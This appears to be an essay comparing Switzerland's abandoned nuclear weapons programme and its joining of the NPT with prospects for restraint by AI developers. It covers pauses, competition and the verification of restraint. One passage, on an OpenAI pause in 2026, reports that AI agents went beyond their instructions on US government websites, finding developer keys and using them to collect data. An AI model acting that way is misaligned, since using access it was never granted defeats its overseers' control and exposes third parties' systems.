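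In the older texts, neutrality is a military idea. The committee that fought the proposed ban on nuclear weapons in 1962 told voters that a country that wanted to be neutral had to be strong, and that giving up nuclear weapons would undermine armed neutrality. The tone had begun to shift by September 1963, when the Federal Council asked parliament to approve the treaty against nuclear tests and wrote about Switzerland's humanitarian tradition and the health dangers of fallout. In 1967 the foreign minister, Willy Spühler, argued that nuclear weapons were too destructive to be of use even in a local war. He also believed that neutrality obliged Switzerland to take part in international dialogue, whereas Bindschedler had argued ten years earlier that it might oblige the country to acquire the bomb.

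The new language had a practical argument behind it. Most officers had wanted battlefield weapons, which the army would have used largely on Swiss soil in a defensive war. Under the 1966 defence concept, planners were to take more account of civilians' needs, which seems hard to reconcile with planning nuclear explosions in such a crowded country.

Jasper's material is good evidence of which arguments ministers could use in public, but not of what moved them in private. In 1963 the Federal Council praised the humanitarian tradition and, at almost the same time, insisted on its freedom to arm. That December, Willi Bretscher, speaking for a committee of the lower house, said that Switzerland could go on examining the question of its own nuclear weapons after signing the test ban. Some officers never changed their minds, and the secret policy document that guided the AAA after 1977 still recommended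 threshold status.

Jasper also links the change in ideas to the Mirage affair, which she thinks ended the army's unquestioned standing as the country's protector. That is plausible, but it makes her explanation harder to separate from Stüssi-Lauterburg's. New ideas may have led Switzerland to give up the nuclear option, or they may have given the government good reasons to drop a plan it no longer wanted to pay for.

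### Foreign pressure and dependence

Switzerland relied on other countries for its weapons as well as its nuclear materials. *Arms Transfers, Neutrality and Britain's Role in the Cold War* (Wyss 2011) shows that it bought almost all its heavy arms from Britain between 1945 and 1958. In November 1957 Bindschedler warned the foreign minister that a neutral could buy arms where it liked only as long as it did not need one particular foreign state to maintain essential parts of its armament. A bomb from a single foreign supplier would have been an extreme case of such dependence. *The Armed Neutrality Paradox* (Nilsson and Wyss 2016) goes further and argues that Western military technology gave outsiders influence over the Swedish and Swiss forces. It covers the late 1940s and early 1950s, so it shows how dependent Switzerland was before the nuclear debate had properly begun.

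The United States was Switzerland's most important nuclear supplier. Chris Tudda's *Reconciling Neutrality and Reality* describes a 1963 exchange over tritium, a form of hydrogen that can boost the explosion of a nuclear weapon but also has harmless uses, such as in watches. When two Swiss companies wanted to import some, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked for visits to Swiss laboratories and a promise of peaceful use. The Swiss science attaché in Washington said that his government would prefer to avoid special safeguards and would itself keep the stock below the American limit. The commission released the gas only after he assured it that Switzerland accepted American safeguards rights.

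Stüssi-Lauterburg found hints that American officials were worried about Swiss intentions from 1961 onwards. He writes that they apparently learned of the MAP report, to their dismay, while the Swiss were still preparing it. He thinks such efforts probably made the Americans keener on a non-proliferation treaty, mainly because Switzerland might set an example for others. According to Tudda, the Soviets were suspicious too, arguing that Switzerland's refusal to rule out a bomb, even after it had joined the test ban, showed that it might turn civil technology into weapons.

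None of this amounts to a threat. In the 1965 talks on renewing their nuclear agreement, the Swiss wanted American supplies for thirty years, and the State Department official in charge recommended agreeing. Canada and France were stricter. That year Canada backed out of a uranium contract and France broke off talks on another, because they wanted a government declaration that the uranium was for civil use only.

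Swiss officials mostly acted on pressure they expected. Benno Zogg, who has studied how Switzerland came to join the NPT, argues that the domestic crisis mattered more than foreign events until 1966. After that, he argues, the foreign ministry, the energy ministry and industry began to fear the consequences of staying outside the treaty. The superpowers had hinted that non-members might have trouble buying uranium and power stations. Switzerland did not belong to the United Nations and had no seat at the negotiations, although many of them took place in Geneva, and it got much of its news about them from Sweden. In November 1967 and May 1968, too late to have much effect, it sent out memoranda asking for limits on the great powers' arms race, a promise never to use nuclear weapons against states without them, and wide membership of the treaty.

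Switzerland also gave up rather little under the treaty, because it could keep its civil nuclear plants and, with them, much of its ability to build a weapon later. A government study commission had concluded in 1967 that the treaty would not restrict any branch of the Swiss economy. The government therefore had little left to lose by giving way to foreign pressure.

### Four dates

The loss of momentum in 1964 fits the domestic explanation best. The Federal Council cut the military's request six weeks after asking parliament for money for Mirage jets. The thaw between the superpowers began in 1963, but Swiss planners did their most serious work in 1963 and 1964. If the programme had depended on the level of threat, that work should have slowed. Ideas were changing too slowly to explain a decision made in June 1964. Foreign pressure may have made the ministers more cautious, but there is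 little evidence of it that spring.

Switzerland signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 because the superpowers had proposed it and other states were joining. The Mirage affair had given the government a reason not to spend money, but no reason to make a binding promise. Sweden signed on 19 August 1968, which ended any hope of a joint Swedish-Swiss project, and the next day Spühler proposed that Switzerland sign too. He later told a parliamentary hearing that Sweden regarded signing as the duty of a neutral. Security also mattered, and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the Swiss signature by more than a year. Switzerland signed one day before West Germany. The Swiss ambassador in Moscow had warned in 1968 that the government might appear to be making its position depend on the Germans, and the date suggests that the warning was fair. If the treaty held, it also removed the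 prospect of a German bomb, which Swiss planners feared.

Switzerland took more than seven years to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though foreign pressure and changed ideas would both predict a quick ratification. Parliament approved the treaty on 14 December 1976, according to the text published by the foreign ministry (FDFA, *Vertrag über die Nichtverbreitung von Kernwaffen*, 1968), and ratification followed in March 1977. Domestic politics explains part of the delay. The officers' society had organised a committee against joining, whose members included the Chief of the General Staff, and the upper house was reluctant. Waiting also made sense because it left Switzerland a way out if the treaty failed. The Swiss had always said that their support depended on enough other states taking part, and West Germany did not ratify until 1975.

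None of the explanations fully accounts for studies that ran until 1988. Fear that the treaty might collapse explains the AAA's official task, but a government that took this danger seriously would have given the committee more than a token budget. Johann Jakob Vischer, Chief of the General Staff in the early years of the AAA, saw no clear will to become a threshold power, at least at government level. Armaments officials, whose posts parliament had created because of the Mirage affair, steered the AAA away from trigger mechanisms and other practical weapons questions. Stüssi-Lauterburg thinks these officials were best able to judge how hard a bomb would be to acquire. The committee probably survived for so long because it cost almost nothing and nobody had to defend it in public. It ended little more than a year after a member of parliament asked what it was for.

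The explanations therefore fit together better than the disagreements among scholars suggest. The Mirage affair stalled the programme, and the NPT turned the stall into a commitment. The new view of neutrality made that commitment easy to defend at home, while the German question explains much of the hedging around it. Paul and Jasper still disagree about whether the danger fell or only the Swiss view of it changed. Jasper is more convincing on this point, because the Swiss reduced their effort without knowing what the Warsaw Pact was planning. Her account is weaker on 1964, when an argument about money came first.

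### Was the choice voluntary?

Switzerland joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty voluntarily. No foreign government forced it to sign, and it could have stayed outside, though with some isolation and a less certain supply of uranium. The Federal Council and parliament knew what they were giving up and argued about it for years before deciding against the bomb by accepting a legal ban.

The word "restraint" fits the years before 1969 less well. The government never accepted or rejected the proposals it had ordered in 1958. It refused to let Chaudet approach suppliers in 1960 and refused Annasohn his money in 1964, but both times it left open whether Switzerland should have the bomb. These refusals were also free choices, but they concerned a diplomatic enquiry and a research budget. By the time Switzerland decided against the bomb, it had not seriously tried to get one for five years.

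## Does the Swiss case support hopes for restraint in AI?

The hope that AI developers might hold back from something dangerous rests partly on history. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the researcher Matthijs Maas lists technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, from weather weapons to nuclear-powered aircraft. Nuclear weapons programmes are his most numerous example. He estimates that states undertook or considered about 31 to 38 of them, and finds that they abandoned the majority. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so 22 to 29 of those programmes did not lead to a lasting arsenal. But the count includes programmes that states only considered, which are easy to abandon, and Switzerland's was closer to these than to programmes in which states had begun to build weapons.

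### The case for the precedent

Carl Robichaud, who co-leads a philanthropic programme on nuclear weapons, argues in Asterisk that the vast majority of states weighed the costs and benefits of a bomb and chose not to build one. Few people at the time expected this. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it was physically able to. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. A secret study he had received a month earlier named eight likely newcomers by 1973. The list included Sweden but not Switzerland, even though Swiss planners finished the MAP report that November. Of the eight, only China, India, Israel and South Africa ever built a bomb.

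Robichaud credits security guarantees from allies, controls on nuclear exports, the threat of sanctions or force, and perhaps above all a norm against acquiring the weapon. Switzerland had few of these reasons to stop. It had no ally to protect it, and it signed the NPT five years before exporters agreed on a list of items that required safeguards, when the treaty was, in Robichaud's words, "more signal than barrier". Its restraint is therefore more encouraging than that of a state that gave up the bomb in return for American protection. But neither Robichaud nor Maas discusses Switzerland, and no work on AI governance appears to argue from the Swiss case in detail.

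Maas warns that people tend to undercount restraint because they remember the weapons states built better than the ones they didn't. When a state drops a project because of its risk or cost, later observers often conclude that the technology never worked and that the state would otherwise have raced for it. The view that a Swiss bomb was always out of reach comes close to this mistake, since Switzerland could probably have built one in ten or fifteen years. But it is just as easy to overcount restraint. The Federal Council put off a decision for much of the 1960s, and someone who knows only the outcome could mistake that delay for a principled choice.

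Maas attributes restraint to real concern about risk, treaties, standing or public pressure in only a few of his cases. In others, he attributes it to cost, political instability or infighting. Switzerland, where a scandal over fighter jets stalled the programme, has much in common with the second group. Maas thinks this gives more opportunities to intervene through law and policy, so he doesn't see it as a reason for despair.

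### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that AI is too unlike nuclear technology for the comparison to guide policy. AI has uses across the whole economy, while the most important political use of nuclear fission is in weapons. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments can keep from others, whereas people can copy trained models and technical knowledge without limit. The closest equivalent to uranium is the advanced computer chip, which few companies produce, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of chips to China, and better algorithms can partly make up for weaker hardware. Even a crude bomb transforms a state's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

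They mainly challenge the idea of an international regime that stops a technology from spreading. An actor's own decision not to build something is a separate matter, but it too achieves less if others can easily copy the technology. Canada and France could delay Swiss uranium contracts, but no government can delay access to a model that anyone can download.

The point that AI gains value gradually, while a bomb is all-or-nothing, is harder to answer. The contrast is not a perfect one, since the ability to build a bomb had some value even without the bomb, which is why the AAA wanted threshold status. Still, refusing the planners their money in 1964 did not leave Switzerland poorer in 1965, whereas an AI company that stopped improving its models would probably start to lose customers within months.

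Horowitz and Kahn allow one exception, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It might give its creator a lasting lead, which would make winning the AI race more like getting the bomb, though in June 2025 they called the concept unproven. In November 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. If the outcome is all-or-nothing, a limit is easier to define but also more tempting to break.

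*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works regularly note that AI is software, that it develops very fast, that private companies lead it, and that the world has no shared view of its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz's central finding is that much of this work does not depend on the two technologies being alike. Researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from failed plans, and use the bold proposals of the 1940s to widen the range of ideas that people take seriously. The Swiss case can likewise be a useful source of questions, but it supports a forecast that AI developers will hold back only if they share the circumstances that let Switzerland do so.

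### Three conditions for holding back alone

Maas names three circumstances that seem to have helped actors give up a technology without an agreement: developing it was slow and uncertain, with no profitable uses along the way; a single institution had strong control of it; or the public disliked it. In 2022, he judged that all three were absent or weaker in AI.

Switzerland's path to a bomb was long, but work along the way could also serve a profitable industry, civil nuclear power, which needed uranium, reactors and physicists too. In practice, the civil and military programmes separated. Electricity companies could buy American reactors without anyone building a Swiss enrichment or reprocessing plant, and the NPT let them keep those reactors, so Switzerland could give up the bomb without giving up the nuclear power business.

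The army, private industry and civilian officials all had a part in Swiss nuclear technology, so no single institution controlled it. But the Federal Council could refuse money for weapons studies, and this veto probably mattered more than who owned the technology. It allowed the council's seven ministers to stall the programme in June 1964 without persuading the officers or the engineers.

Public aversion to nuclear weapons was too weak to explain Switzerland's restraint. Voters twice rejected limits on the weapons, and the government moved away from them anyway. Because Switzerland showed restraint while only partly meeting Maas's conditions, the absence of those conditions in AI is weaker evidence against restraint than it first appears.

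AI developers still face a harder choice than the Swiss did, mainly because they make money at almost every step. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), roughly 40 per cent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI. The models that earn the money also carry the risk, so AI does not yet have an equivalent of the imported power reactor. Creating one would mean separating useful systems from the most dangerous ones. Robichaud asks whether norms of precaution could emerge around AI that improves itself, and OpenAI's proposed limit on superintelligence is another attempt to draw such a line. But Robichaud concedes that it is hard to tell whether someone is using computing power for good or ill, whereas nuclear inspectors can look for plutonium.

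No one has a veto over AI as a whole like the one the Federal Council had over the Swiss programme. Competing companies develop the leading models, and Chinese developers release models that anyone can download. Individual governments can block some models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that US export controls had taken two models from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, out of use for several weeks. But when journalists asked President Trump about AI in September, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

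Aversion has changed more than the other conditions since Maas wrote, and much of it now comes from inside the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the US government to support an international framework that could slow development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi. Companies need their employees to train models, so employees may have more influence than voters here. When OpenAI paused some work in August, Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom argued that more OpenAI researchers would have left without the pause.

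### Leaders and followers

The largest difference between Switzerland and the AI companies is that Switzerland was not in the lead. Other states already had the bomb, so nuclear weapons would exist whatever Switzerland did. In AI, people mostly ask the leaders to hold back. In a September 2026 letter, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the leading laboratories to agree on a common pace until safety work had caught up (New York State Assembly, 2026).

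A leader that holds back alone may hand first place to a rival. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* acknowledged this, writing that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single laboratory from slowing down. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone may be safer if all slow down but each loses by slowing down alone. Switzerland had a mild version of this problem with West Germany, but it could rely on two superpowers that already had the bomb and wanted everyone else to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The governments that might press others to hold back in AI are themselves competing for the lead.

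The leading nuclear powers set a much worse example than Switzerland. American proposals after 1945 to put atomic energy under international control failed, and one of the works that Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviet Union saw them as a way to preserve the American lead. When the Cold War ended, according to Robichaud, the two superpowers were still aiming 57,000 nuclear weapons at each other.

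Maas describes restraint by leading nuclear powers. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons, and the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb of ten gigatons, about 670,000 times the power of the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never carried out. These countries could give up such weapons because they kept other nuclear weapons. Their cases give more support than Switzerland's to the modest hope that an AI company could refuse to develop one especially dangerous ability while it continued with everything else.

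Switzerland is a closer match for a smaller state today that has money and good universities but no leading AI company, and is deciding whether to build a frontier model. Such a state can buy most of the benefits from abroad, as Swiss electricity companies bought reactors. It can also wait to see what its neighbours do. "Chips for Peace", a proposal in Hatz's review, would share the benefits of AI among member states and restrict supplies for non-members. Swiss history suggests that this bargain can work, since fear of losing access to uranium and power stations helped to bring Switzerland into the NPT. But a state that trains no models of its own can still download one, and most of the danger remains if smaller states hold back while the leaders continue.

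### The OpenAI pause of 2026

OpenAI, a leading AI company, paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model had gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause it also disclosed that its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Some had found developer keys and used them to collect data from the Department of Education, which turned out to be public. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, and said it expected to pause again. On 28 September it delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

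OpenAI clearly could have carried on, whereas it is uncertain whether Switzerland had the means to do so. But OpenAI's decision was also much smaller. Maas defines restraint as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely, and OpenAI stopped for less than two weeks to continue more safely. Earlier in the summer, it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Anthropic maintained in August that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) concluded that neither company was stopping.

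The September pause shows that a leading company can stop without waiting for its rivals, even while it prepares to sell shares to the public. It is weak evidence about whether a company could withstand a long pause, because a competitor gains very little in twelve days. A six-month pause during which rivals released better models would test that.

Outsiders also had to rely on OpenAI for the dates. Condon reported that the decision to pause came hours after a disclosure on 25 September, but OpenAI later said the pause began on 20 September. News that training had resumed appeared in Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) on 24 October, more than three weeks after OpenAI says the pause ended.

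### Convincing rivals

If rivals cannot see whether a developer is holding back, they have little reason to do the same. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a related problem, using "restraint" to mean a US promise not to threaten other states' survival with powerful AI, even if it easily could. Without a believable promise, a frightened rival might attack first.

Many of the sacrifices a government could make to show that its promise is sincere would prove little. An aggressive government could also spend money up front to look peaceful, because it gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack until it is strong enough to win. A public promise puts a country's reputation at stake, but a state that dominates all others may stop caring about its reputation. Its intentions may also change as its leaders change or its power grows. Patell and Guest are more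 hopeful about placing assets in escrow, which the United States would lose if it broke its word. Those assets would have to be extremely valuable, because losing them would have to matter more to the United States than gaining domination.

The other way is to make the abuse impossible, for instance by building AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities or reliably refuse to use them. Rivals would then have to check that the systems they know of are like this and that no secret ones exist, and nobody can yet do either with confidence. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where rivals doubt that America could gain such an advantage or would want to abuse it, because modest reassurance may then be enough.

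Switzerland's promise of restraint was much easier to make than a similar promise about AI would be. A Swiss bomb would never have let the country dominate its neighbours, so they had less to fear if it cheated. Some Swiss planners still wanted threshold status, but foreign governments did not have to trust them, because Switzerland had no plant for making fissile material and accepted inspection under the NPT.

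An AI company that pauses keeps its chips, staff and trained models, and can restart quickly. By Patell and Guest's reasoning, a short pause is a weak signal, because a company determined to win the race would also stop for two weeks if that kept regulators away. *Pacing the Frontier* therefore calls for tools that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time, according to Fortune. Switzerland had similar assurances before it ratified the treaty, because international inspectors were already at work and West Germany had ratified it.
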